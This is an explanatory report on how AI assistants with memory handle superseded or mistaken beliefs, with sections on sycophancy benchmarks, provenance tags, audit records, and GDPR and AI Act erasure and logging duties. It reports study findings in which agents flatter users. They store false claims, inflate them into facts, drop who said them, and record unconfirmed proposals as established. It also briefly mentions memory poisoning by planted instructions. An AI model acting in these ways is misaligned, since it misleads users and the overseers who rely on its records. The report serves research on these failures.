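An ordinary edit to a model's weights can leave it unable to answer a question about the past even though the old fact hasn't been removed. AToKe measures only the answers, and Yin and colleagues didn't test whether another method could recover the lost ones. Their results do show that an edit's effect can depend heavily on how a question is worded. MEND produced the new answer to 80.5% of questions in the form used for editing, but to only 40.6% of reworded questions. GRACE, which stores its edits in a separate lookup table, got both dated answers right for 93.5% of the TimeConflict facts. When Huang and colleagues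 reworded the questions, its accuracy fell to that of the unedited model, because GRACE doesn't change the original weights.

Editing a model's weights is therefore a poor way to keep an old fact, and it may not remove the fact either. A model that no longer names John Tory may still hold information about him that another question could bring out, just as the models in Li and colleagues' test used outcomes they never mentioned. For questions about the past, a designer would do better to keep dated entries in a store, where a program can check whether the old value is still there.

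## Mistaken corrections and sycophancy

A resolver can work correctly and still leave the store wrong if the user who supplied the new belief was mistaken. Suppose Mara takes a blood thinner. On 3 May, her pharmacist writes that she shouldn't take ibuprofen with it, and her assistant stores the warning. On 10 June, Mara confuses ibuprofen with paracetamol and tells the assistant that the warning is out of date and ibuprofen is fine. On 1 August, she asks what to take for a headache.

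If the assistant accepts her correction, the three policies lead to these results:

| Policy | What the model sees on 1 August | If the pharmacist repeats the warning on 2 August |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | "Ibuprofen is fine" | The system has to store the warning afresh, and can delete the false claim |
| Keep with tags | "Ibuprofen is fine", tagged current, and the warning, tagged superseded | The system swaps the tags, and the false claim stays in view |
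| Archive | "Ibuprofen is fine" | The system restores the warning and archives the false claim |

None of these methods reliably protects Mara on 1 August. Tagging comes closest, because the model can still read the warning, but the tag marks it as the entry to disregard. In Vinayaka's tests, wrong tags did nearly as much harm as removing the facts.

The policies differ more once somebody notices the mistake. Only tagging and archiving allow the warning to be restored, as with any wrongly retired belief. But they also keep "Ibuprofen is fine", which deletion can remove completely. If a search later returns that belief without its tag, it can affect an answer.

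Most corrections about a user's own life are probably right, so an assistant that resisted them to avoid these problems would keep sending Mara's parcels to old addresses. A designer therefore needs to know how easily a user can talk a model out of a correct belief, and what the memory system does with the claim afterwards.

### When a model can see its first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested how a model's own earlier answer affects its response to advice. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which of two latitudes was right for a given city. A second prompt then offered advice from an invented model, along with its stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's answer, disagreed with it, or was blank.

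In half the conditions, Gemma could see its first answer when it made its final choice. In the other half, "xx" replaced the answer. Nobody could run this experiment on people, because they would remember their first answer, but a model's only record of its answer is the text in its context window.

Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice disagreed with the first answer, the rates were 39.2% with the answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. When the first answer was visible and the advice agreed or was blank, Gemma never changed it.

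Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was just copying the visible answer. They gave it an easy task, choosing which of two numbers was even, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time in those cases, compared with 8.8% when its actual first answer was displayed, so it was still using the question.

The second finding concerns how much weight Gemma gave to disagreement. Let c be its confidence in its first answer and a the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser disagrees, Bayes' rule gives the new confidence as:

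c × (1 − a) / (c × (1 − a) + (1 − c) × a)

A model that is 80% confident in its answer and hears an opposing view from an adviser who is right 70% of the time should drop to 63% confidence and keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, on average. A shift of that size would take the model in this example to 37%, and it would switch answers. Advice that agreed with Gemma's answer moved its confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

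Even an adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way choice, which is no better than a coin toss, had this effect. Gemma abandoned its hidden answer more than half the time unless it had been at least 77% confident.

A model should therefore be harder to persuade when it can see its past belief than when the belief is hidden. This doesn't by itself favor either policy, because the model resists changing a visible answer whether the answer is right or wrong. The effect also depended on whose answer it was. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model, it changed the answer 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). A memory store usually presents an old belief as a note rather than as the model's own earlier reply, so a note about the pharmacist's letter may not make the model any harder to persuade.

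Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o showed both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to answers it could see, but Kumaran and colleagues couldn't measure its confidence. These models are now old, and the evidence on a wider range is mixed. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) collected responses from 59 model versions and found that changing the stated author of an answer changed how the models rated it. But the label apparently didn't make models defend errors, since all 34 versions in a matched test corrected every wrong answer in the comparison, whoever was named as the author.

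Models' tendency to follow bad advice seems more persistent. Satla and Nagaraj asked models to find their way across a grid with the whole map in view. Compared with no advice, misleading advice cut the success rate of Cohere's Command A by 18.75 percentage points and that of GPT-4.1-mini by 13.5 points.

### How a remark becomes a stored fact

If a user persuades a model of a mistaken claim in an ordinary chat, the damage ends with the chat. An agent with memory may save the claim, and may then treat it as established background in a later session. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this persistent sycophancy in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*. They built a benchmark for it, PASB, with 1,600 tasks, and ran it with 16 models on two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw.

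Each task has two chats. In the first, a user makes a questionable claim over five turns. The test program then wipes the conversation and opens a new chat with three neutral questions, so the agent can carry the claim forward only in notes it chose to write. In one task, the user insists that throwing things away is never right and describes a keep-everything method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saved this as the user's preference. When asked in the second chat for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent told the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

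A separate model judged whether the later answers sided with the claim, reasoned from it, presented it as fact or extended it. On average, each of these four failures occurred in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't. The second figure isn't zero because a model can make the same mistake as the user without a saved note.

The agents chose which claims to save, so the 32.5-point gap does not isolate the effect of saving. A model that finds a claim persuasive may save it and later side with it again, but it might have sided with it even without saving it. The gap shrinks to 28.4 points when comparing runs of the same task, and to 25.3 when comparing runs of the same model and agent program. Neither comparison fully removes the problem, but failures were more common with saved claims in all 32 combinations of model and program, so the notes probably had some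 effect.

The wording of a claim strongly influenced whether an agent saved it. Hermes-Agent saved 74% of claims phrased as notes for the record but only 23% of the same claims phrased as opinions. OpenClaw saved 77% of claims phrased as procedures and 7% of those phrased as opinions. Mara's false correction would be more likely to last if she phrased it as a rule ("From now on, treat ibuprofen as safe for me") than if she mentioned it in passing.

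Agents also changed claims as they saved them. In 38.8% of runs, they gave the claim more authority than the user had, storing a passing view as a stable preference, a background fact or a standing procedure. In 25.0% of runs, they dropped the attribution to the user. One user described Chapter 11 bankruptcy as a strategic "reset button" for business owners. Hermes-Agent, running a small Qwen model, stored a single line beginning "User notes". OpenClaw, running a larger one, wrote the view into a profile of the user's business background and philosophy, and its later answers got the worst possible score on all four measures.

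*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found the same behavior in an audit of two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenJarvis. When the agents stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, they recorded 86% to 100% of them as confirmed information or facts about the user.

Saved claims also affect answers on other subjects. When the second chat moved to a different area of life, answers relied on the claim in 43.4% of runs with a saved note and 17.8% of runs without one. For example, "Ibuprofen is fine" might turn up in a packing list for Mara's holiday as well as in an answer about a headache.

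Newer models are much less likely to repeat a user's mistake. With Hermes-Agent, the overall failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6-Sol, and with OpenClaw it fell from 53.5% to 12.7%. Across the four model families for which Mao and colleagues tested successive generations, the latest models failed in 40.8% of runs with a saved claim and 16.8% without. For their predecessors, the rates were 75.9% and 47.3%. The latest models' failure rate was still 24 points higher with a saved claim, not much smaller than the earlier difference of 29 points.

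### Four remedies

Mao and colleagues tried four ways to stop a saved claim from shaping later answers, all with one model, MiniMax-M3:

- **Retraction in conversation:** the user takes the claim back, without mentioning the agent's notes.
- **Editing the note:** the user asks the agent to correct or delete what it stored.
- **Downgrading all notes:** an instruction tells the agent to treat everything in its memory as unverified.
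- **Preventing the save:** before the agent can store the claim, it receives either a weak warning or a strong instruction not to.

They tested the first three after the first chat, with two turns of correction. The table shows how often later answers still relied on the claim. The figures for the first three cover follow-up questions about the claim's subject, while those for prevention cover all questions, so the starting points differ slightly.

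| Remedy | Hermes-Agent, before and after | OpenClaw, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction in conversation | 36.3% → 33.6% | 37.9% → 35.1% |
| Editing the note | 36.3% → 30.3% | 37.9% → 31.6% |
| Downgrading all notes | 36.3% → 27.8% | 37.9% → 29.4% |
| Weak warning against saving | 35.3% → 33.6% | 36.5% → 34.3% |
| Strong instruction against saving | 35.3% → 29.3% | 36.5% → 29.9% |

The changes look small partly because the failure rate had little room to fall. MiniMax-M3 saved the claim in fewer than a quarter of runs, and even when it saved nothing, it failed in 30.0% of runs with Hermes-Agent and 32.6% with OpenClaw. The strong instruction and editing the notes each lowered failure to about that level. Retraction in conversation lowered it only about half as far, perhaps because the user's change of mind was often not saved to the file that the next session reads.

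Editing the note worked even though, after two turns, 75.2% of the saved claims remained in Hermes-Agent's notes and 76.5% in OpenClaw's. Deletion therefore can't explain most of the improvement. Mao and colleagues don't say how the surviving notes had changed, but the agents may have put the correction beside the claim or weakened its wording, which would be closer to tagging.

The strong instruction also did more than prevent saving. With Hermes-Agent, it cut the share of runs with a saved claim from 22.8% to 14.2%. Based on the failure rates above, a saved claim raised this combination's failure rate by about 23 percentage points, so that 8.6-point drop should have lowered overall failure by about 2 points, but overall failure fell by 6. The share of runs in which the stored version overstated the claim also fell, from 34.1% to 23.5%, which may account for some of the difference.

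Downgrading every note gave the lowest failure rates, both on the same subject and on others. It is also the least selective remedy, because it casts the same doubt on Mara's home address as on her views about ibuprofen. Mao and colleagues didn't measure how much useful personalisation was lost with each remedy, but Pulipaka and colleagues measured this loss for a similar one, in which a model saw only those memories whose similarity to the question passed a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0% to 60% cut sycophantic failures from 88% to 14%, but increased failures to use a needed memory from 20% to 97%.

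A more selective instruction did better in the tests. An automatic search that rewrote the prompt in response to past failures produced guidelines under which the model had to judge how relevant each memory was and never treat the user's beliefs as fact. No other prompt tested beat it on both sycophancy and the use of helpful memories.

### What extraction leaves out

Retraction works much better before the system writes its memory. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user holds a misconception about science, medicine or a moral choice. They then gave models a multiple-choice question on the same point, along with either the full conversation or only the memories that Mem0, MemOS or Zep had extracted from it. They counted a model as sycophantic if it answered correctly without context but switched to the user's wrong option when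 given the conversation or the memories.

The memory systems made this more common for every model. On the science and medical questions, GPT-5.2 switched 1.1% of the time with the full conversation and 2.6% to 3.7% with a memory system. On the moral questions, the rate rose from 5.7% with the full conversation to 18.1% with Zep and 41.2% with Mem0. Bensal and colleagues also varied how the user and the assistant behaved in the original conversation. These are the rates for the moral questions:

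| Original conversation | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant supports the user's mistake | 15.5% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
| The assistant pushes back, and the user persists | 5.3% | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| The assistant pushes back, and the user gives way | 0.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

The assistant's objections made almost no difference with Mem0, because the system mostly extracted what the user said. If Mara's assistant had replied on 10 June that ibuprofen can cause bleeding with her medicine, that warning would probably not have reached the store, but her claim would have. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

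This seems to conflict with Mao and colleagues' finding that retraction in conversation has little effect, but timing probably explains the difference. In Bensal and colleagues' test, the user concedes in the same conversation that the system extracts memories from, so the change of mind becomes part of the memory. In PASB, the change of mind comes after the agent has written its note.

Accurate claims influenced the models just as strongly. When the user was right and the model had been wrong, memory led it to the right answer for 72% to 87% of the moral questions and 38% to 43% of the others. The moral figures are based on few cases, since GPT-5.2, for instance, got only about 10 of the 200 questions wrong unaided. Even so, they show why a system can't simply discount what users tell it, because the same mechanism stores both Mara's mistake and her new address.

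Bensal and colleagues then tried three changes to Mem0. The last column gives accuracy on a separate test of ordinary recall from long conversations.

| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy, moral questions | Accuracy on ordinary recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's messages included in extraction | 20.3% | 75.2% |
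| Prose summary of the conversation instead of extracted facts | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Including the assistant's messages helped, even though the method crudely relabelled them as the user's. As a result, some memories recorded the mistake and its correction as one conflicted opinion held by the user. The summaries recorded who had said what but couldn't incorporate later changes, so they would probably get worse as a history grew. These tests ran in March 2026, a month before Mem0 released the design that also stores what the assistant says, so the current version may perform better.

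### Old and new claims together

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how models use relevant memories after a search has found them. Its five tasks test whether a model can refuse to treat a memory as evidence, keep a preference within its proper scope, follow verified evidence over a memory that contradicts it, choose the current version of a changed preference, and use a valid preference when it should. The paper tests two models with seven memory systems.

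In the plain factual questions, the user says something wrong in one chat, such as that the Great Wall is visible from space, and asks about it neutrally in a later one. Every memory system made both models less accurate on these questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 74.3% without a memory system and between 56.3% and 63.4% with one.

In the task on changed preferences, a small model, Qwen3-8B, using Mem0 answered correctly 53.1% of the time when the search found only the updated preference, and 26.4% when it found both versions. The two groups contain different questions, so the old version may not account for the whole difference. Still, a small model may well keep using a false claim that stays in the store after a correction.

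Xiang and colleagues also tried two simple instructions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One, a reminder to use memory only when appropriate, raised accuracy by 31.6 points on conflicts between memory and evidence when the model had the full conversation. But it lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on questions where the model should have used the user's preferences. Averaged over all five tasks, it slightly reduced accuracy with each of the three memory systems tested.

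The second instruction, given after the model answered, was "Are you sure?" Average accuracy fell by 9.9 to 27.7 points. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the question made the model rely more on misleading memories. However, some of the largest drops, 22 to 46 points, came in the task where relying on memory was correct. Those drops fit at least as well with the model abandoning correct answers when challenged, as Gemma did when an adviser disagreed. Under either explanation, asking a model to think again is a poor test of whether its memory is right.

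### What a tag must say

A tag reading "current" or "superseded" records the outcome of a disagreement and leaves out everything that would help a model or a person judge it. For Mara's correction, a more useful note would have three further parts:

| Part of the note | Mara's correction | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Who said it | Mara, on 10 June | Weighing her authority on this subject |
| On what grounds | None given | Deciding whether to check before relying on it |
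| What it replaced | The warning in her pharmacist's letter of 3 May | Showing that there is a conflict, and restoring the warning if necessary |

With this note, the model could tell on 1 August that a patient had contradicted a pharmacist without giving a reason, and could suggest that she check before taking ibuprofen. A bare note that says "Ibuprofen is fine", tagged current, doesn't show that the claim was disputed. None of these experiments compares a full note like this with a bare one. The evidence for full notes is indirect and comes from separate findings that claims do more harm when agents inflate them, and less when the record includes the opposing argument.

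Recording the speaker is the simplest of the three, but a system also needs a rule for whom to trust. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) describes a memory that enforces such rules in software. It never merges trusted and untrusted entries, and a value that the user stated outranks any other. If an action would rely on an untrusted value, the system first shows the user where the value came from and asks for confirmation. These rules suit the threat the paper addresses, a document that plants false instructions in an agent's memory. But they would give the wrong result for Mara, because her mistaken claim would outrank her pharmacist's warning. A better rule would depend on the subject, so that the system trusts Mara over anyone else about where she lives but trusts the pharmacist over her about how her medicines interact.

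The grounds recorded for a belief should name a source that a person can check, such as "Pharmacist's letter, 3 May", rather than the model's stated confidence, such as "90% confident". Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues against treating stated confidence as a measure of reliability, because it mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer. The probabilities the model assigns to possible answers follow the evidence more closely.

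A system has to keep the record of what a claim replaced, even after later changes. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) proposes that each stored item should carry its full history of values, each with a time and a source, and that forgetting or revising an item should preserve this history for as long as the item can be reached. But it also requires a correct memory to return the most recent unarchived value. By that standard, a store that returned "ibuprofen is fine" to Mara would be working correctly. A history of sources makes a mistaken correction easier to undo, but when the newer value has weaker support, the system still needs a way to keep the older one in force or mark the two as in dispute.

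Sources are also easy to lose when agents rewrite their notes. *Ask, Forget, Repair* reports that two simpler defences, a keyword filter on what enters memory and an expiry date on text copied directly from tools, made no difference for any model, because what lasted was the model's own notes. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) describes a related problem with tracing false claims through a memory that several agents share. Tracing by exact wording and cited sources could miss false claims that agents had restated without a citation, and could count cautious notes as false because they cited a false source. The study switched to having a model judge what each note asserted.

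A system that records sources in separate fields, outside the text the model rewrites, should avoid some of these losses. It can also repair entries that the false one influenced. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, withdrawing a source removes everything it influenced, so if Mara takes back her claim on 2 August, the packing list that included ibuprofen is deleted too.

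## Auditing what a system used to believe and erasing it on request

Removing everything that a false claim influenced repairs a memory store, but it can also destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Suppose Mara's assistant orders her a work laptop on 10 March and ships it to Austin, the only current address it has for her, which her employer supplied. She never receives it. In April, the employer asks an auditor whether the assistant was at fault. By then, the store lists Dallas as her home since 1 February, so the order looks careless.

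### What the auditor needs

To judge the order fairly, the auditor needs answers to four questions:

| Question | Answer | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system hold on 10 March? | Mara lives in Austin | The entry's record time, 1 March to 20 March |
| Where did the belief come from? | The employer's message of 1 March | A link from the entry to the message |
| When and why did the system drop it? | On 20 March, because the employer reported a mistake | The end of the record time, with a reason |
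| What did the model read before it placed the order? | The Austin entry and anything else the search returned | A saved copy of the prompt |

The auditor can't answer the first question from valid time alone. After the correction, a search by valid time would return "Dallas" for 10 March, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the assistant had ignored a correct address. Only the record time shows that the assistant had "Austin" stored that day.

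The memory system in *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite problem. It gives each value one set of dates, starting when the message that states it arrives. It would date Austin from 1 March to 20 March, which is what the auditor needs, but it would also wrongly give Austin as Mara's actual home on 10 March. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their system misdates changes that people report late.

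The reason for dropping a belief affects who is to blame. If Mara had moved from Austin to Dallas on 20 March, Austin would have been the right address for the laptop. Qin and Lu's labels, "superseded" and "contradicted", let the auditor distinguish a belief that became outdated from one that was wrong. The clinical system in *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* records why it retires each memory and links to any replacement.

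The last question matters because the search may miss the right belief even when the store holds it, and the model may have read a summary instead of the original entry. *Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity* (2026) argues that summaries must keep links to their sources so that an auditor can trace a conclusion to the passage that supports it.

Saving only what users say isn't enough either. Niksarli and Baheti leave the assistant's replies out of their store because they assume a model can generate them again. In their test, the store returned the answer to only 2 of 10 questions about what the assistant had said.

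### Records and recollection

If the auditor instead asks the people involved what they believed in March, knowing how things turned out can distort their judgement. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory about a one-in-three chance, while those who had read that the British won put it at more than half. Asking students to answer as if they didn't know the result didn't remove the effect.

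People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall those predictions. They tended to overestimate how confident they had been about events they later believed had happened. Mara's employer might likewise sincerely remember having had doubts about Austin all along.

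Language models have a similar weakness. In the test by Li and colleagues, models that had to ignore later events still made forecasts that reflected them. If in April the auditor asks the assistant why it chose Austin, it will have to construct an explanation from what is in its prompt then. That explanation may be plausible, but it isn't a record of what happened on 10 March.

Nor can the auditor rely on having the model make the decision again. When a language model judges which of two contradictory facts to keep, its verdict can vary from run to run. Wang (2026), in *TOKI*, measures how often this happens. If the model picks one fact with probability p, two independent runs will disagree with probability:

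2 × p × (1 − p)

A model that prefers Dallas to Austin 80% of the time would therefore give conflicting verdicts in 32% of pairs of runs. Wang tested several designs with the same model, at a setting that makes its answers vary. Those that asked the model afresh each time got conflicting verdicts in 17% to 20% of consecutive pairs. TOKI, Wang's own system, got none in 245 pairs, because it saves each verdict before changing the store and rereads it when the same question comes up. It also saves the prompt, the model version and the settings with the verdict, so the auditor can see how the model reached it.

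### TOKI's audit records

TOKI keeps the rejected fact as well as the decision. In Wang's example, a store lists penicillin as Alice's medication from March, and on 15 April another source reports amoxicillin. TOKI can choose the newer fact, choose the one with the higher confidence score, wait for a clinician to decide, or apply a written policy. Whichever method it uses, it saves the chosen fact as a current row and adds an audit row with the sources of both facts, the method and the time of the decision.

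Ordinary searches return only the current rows, and an auditor searches the audit rows separately. This design archives each old belief with an explanation of why it was replaced. For Mara, an audit row from 20 March would show that Dallas had replaced Austin, which messages supported each city, and which rule was used to choose between them.

Wang uses the term "audit erasure" for the loss of an overwritten fact, a technical fault unrelated to legal requests for erasure. By Wang's criteria, five of six existing memory systems have this fault, including Graphiti, Zep and both of Mem0's designs. Wang didn't assess the sixth on this point. The criteria are strict, since any system without a versioned audit row fails. An auditor could often find the old value in Graphiti or Mem0's 2026 design, but might not be able to tell why the system used the new one instead.

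Adding audit rows raised TOKI's accuracy by 86 percentage points on a set of questions that depended on overridden facts. A small comparison with Mem0, Graphiti and Zep on more general questions showed no clear difference. Audit rows are therefore useful for explaining past decisions, but there is little evidence that they improve everyday answers.

### Preserving old models

The old model itself is the best record of the beliefs in its weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the value of research on past models and concerns about safety and the models' possible welfare. An investigator with access to a retired model could give it the original prompt instead of asking its successor what the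 old model would have done.

Anthropic also plans to interview models before retiring them and to keep the answers. These interviews will at least date from when the model was in use, although its account of itself may still be wrong. Anthropic's promise to keep the weights doesn't give outside auditors a right to use them.

A preserved model wouldn't be enough to explain the laptop order, because its weights contain nothing about Mara. The auditor would also need the prompt, including the memories in it, any tool results, and the model's settings. Even then, a second run might produce a different answer. The auditor can see what the assistant did on 10 March from the saved output, and can run the old model repeatedly to check whether it would usually do the same.

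Keeping old models can also conflict with privacy, because a model that learned personal information in training may still contain it, and methods for removing facts from weights are incomplete. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, so regulators have to assess whether someone could extract the data.

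### When a status tag satisfies the law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. If the company that runs Mara's assistant is based in the EU, the GDPR covers her data even though she lives in Texas. Four of its provisions bear on superseded beliefs:

| Provision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(d), accuracy | The company must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. It must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. |
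| Article 16, rectification | Mara can have inaccurate data about her corrected and incomplete data completed. |
| Article 17, erasure | Mara can have her data erased on certain grounds, for instance if the company no longer needs it or if she withdraws the consent it relied on. |
| Article 18, restriction | If Mara disputes the accuracy of her data, the company must limit its use, in most cases to storage, while it checks. |

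Whether a record is accurate depends on what it is meant to show. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces a very similar law, gives the example of someone who moves from London to Manchester. A record that she lives in London is now inaccurate, but a record that she once lived there is still accurate. By the same reasoning, the company can satisfy the accuracy rule by recording that Boston was Mara's home until 1 February.

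Austin is different because Mara never lived there. The company can't keep Austin as a past address, but it would be accurate to record that from 1 March to 20 March the assistant believed she lived there. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Nowak* (2017), a case about exam scripts under the law that preceded the GDPR. It held that a candidate's wrong answers are not inaccurate data, because the script is meant to show what the candidate knew at the time. The Information Commissioner's Office likewise accepts that a hospital may keep a mistaken diagnosis, even after correcting it, to explain the treatment that followed.

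The tag therefore has to be more specific than "superseded", which could imply that Mara used to live in Austin. A tag such as "Reported by employer on 1 March; withdrawn as mistaken on 20 March" would not imply this.

The company may have to erase a belief even if it is accurate. The court in *Nowak* added that a candidate might be able to have a script erased once nobody needed it. Suppose Mara closes her account and asks the company to erase every address it has held for her. If the company no longer needs them, it must delete Boston and Dallas along with Austin, even though both were correct. Tagging or archiving them wouldn't be enough, because storing personal data counts as processing it.

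Article 17 also lets the company keep data it needs to comply with a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. If the dispute over the laptop could end in court, the company would have good grounds to keep the Austin entry, its source and the order. It would have a much weaker case for keeping the Boston entry, which had no part in the decision. The company normally has one month to respond to Mara's request, so it needs to be able to separate these records quickly.

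### Logging duties under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or have them developed, to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

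None of these duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, and its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

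European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing technical standards. Systems on the market before these dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

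An assistant that orders laptops is probably not a high-risk system, but one that ranks job applicants would be. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't clearly require a copy of every superseded belief. It lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, a log could arguably refer to a memory entry by number without repeating its contents. The log would then contain less personal data, but an auditor could learn little from it once the company deleted the entry.

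Each law also makes exceptions for the other. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduce the two articles, under which the six-month minimum doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise. The amended Act states that, with narrow exceptions, it doesn't affect the GDPR. But the GDPR lets a company refuse erasure when a legal obligation requires it to keep the data.

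A reasonable interpretation is that the company may keep what the logging duty requires, for as long as that duty lasts, and must erase the rest. Courts will have to confirm this once the duties apply. The position would be clearer if the AI Office, the EU body that supervises some of these systems, used its power under the Digital Omnibus to order a company to retain particular documents.

### Erasing a belief while keeping some of the audit trail

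A delete command doesn't always erase data. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) found that deleting a memory in version 2.2.1 of Mem0's open-source software wrote its old text into an unencrypted history table. The table helps an auditor, but a company that relied on the command to meet Mara's request would still hold her address.

Companies have several ways to balance the two duties. Each leaves the auditor with a different amount of information about the laptop:

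| Method | What the auditor can still learn | What the method sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| Separate log with restricted access and an expiry date | Everything, until the log expires | Some of Mara's privacy until then, and the evidence afterwards |
| Marker showing that the company removed something | That the store once held a home city, which the company deleted at Mara's request | The city, its source and the reason for the order |
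| Destroying the encryption key | That encrypted records existed, and possibly how they were connected | The contents, for everyone |

A separate log preserves the most evidence, but the company needs a legal ground for everything in it. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports that Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation in 2022 for logging too much information about erasure requests. The paper recommends keeping erased data out of logs, recording only what is essential, and setting an expiry date. In Mara's case, the company could keep the entries behind the laptop order in a log that only its legal staff can open, and delete them when the time limit for a claim passes.

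At the other extreme, Islam and colleagues' system leaves a marker of removal, or tombstone, that identifies the type of fact deleted but not its value. If the auditor asked what the system held on 10 March, it would return the reason "deleted at the user's request" instead of an answer. The auditor would at least know that the gap was deliberate. In tests where users only described the fact they wanted forgotten, no deleted value reached the model, although the conversations were artificial.

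The system deletes every value of a fact together, so if Mara asked it to forget Austin, it would also delete Boston and Dallas, and she would have to give her current address again. It can also delete related messages that contain useful details, a loss that Islam and colleagues didn't measure. Earlier snapshots, cached answers and run logs remain unless the company clears them separately.

*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a system that records an erasure request in a tamper-evident log before it deletes anything. If it can't write to the log, it cancels the deletion. This guarantees a record of every erasure, but a fault in the log could delay an erasure that Mara is legally entitled to. The procedure doesn't cover backups or copies on other machines.

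Destroying an encryption key can make copies unreadable even when ordinary deletion misses them. The company encrypts each memory and, when Mara asks for erasure, destroys the key needed to read it and any copies in old backups. A separate key for each memory isn't enough, however, because a model may have copied the address into a summary that has its own key.

Ameur and colleagues address this with a system called Linera. It makes the key of each derived memory depend on the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote that memory. If the company destroys the key to one message, every summary or fact that the message could have influenced becomes unreadable, and nobody has to find them first. In a test on ten long conversations, an attacker with all the files and the remaining keys tried to recover 71 secrets that the system was supposed to have forgotten:

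| Method of erasure | Secrets recovered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| Destroying a separate key for each memory | 67 |
| Linera | 0 |

The drawback is that Linera also erases memories that contain nothing from the forgotten message. If users erase a random share p of their messages, a memory that the model wrote with f messages in view survives with a probability of about:

(1 − p)^f

When users erase 1% of messages, a memory written from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one written from 100 has a 37% chance. In the test, erasing 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of the memories when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. The shorter extracts also produced better answers. The company can have the model rewrite lost memories from the surviving messages, which takes one model call for each affected session or extract.

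Mara's correction shows why the losses spread. If the Austin entry was in the model's context when it stored Dallas on 20 March, destroying the key to the Austin message would also make the Dallas entry unreadable. The model could extract Dallas again from the employer's second message. But if that message read "Dallas, not Austin", it would contain the city Mara wanted erased, so the company would have to destroy that message's key too. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't remove information that a user repeats in another message.

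Destroying an encryption key may not count as erasure in law. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes an encrypted audit log, says this depends on the jurisdiction, the company's retention policy, and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person. Linera leaves the connections between memories unencrypted, so a company would have to check whether they could still be linked to Mara. Deleting the key for a single event is also not enough in *Agent Flight Recorder*'s design, because a master key for each period generates the event keys, and anyone who still has it can recreate the deleted one.

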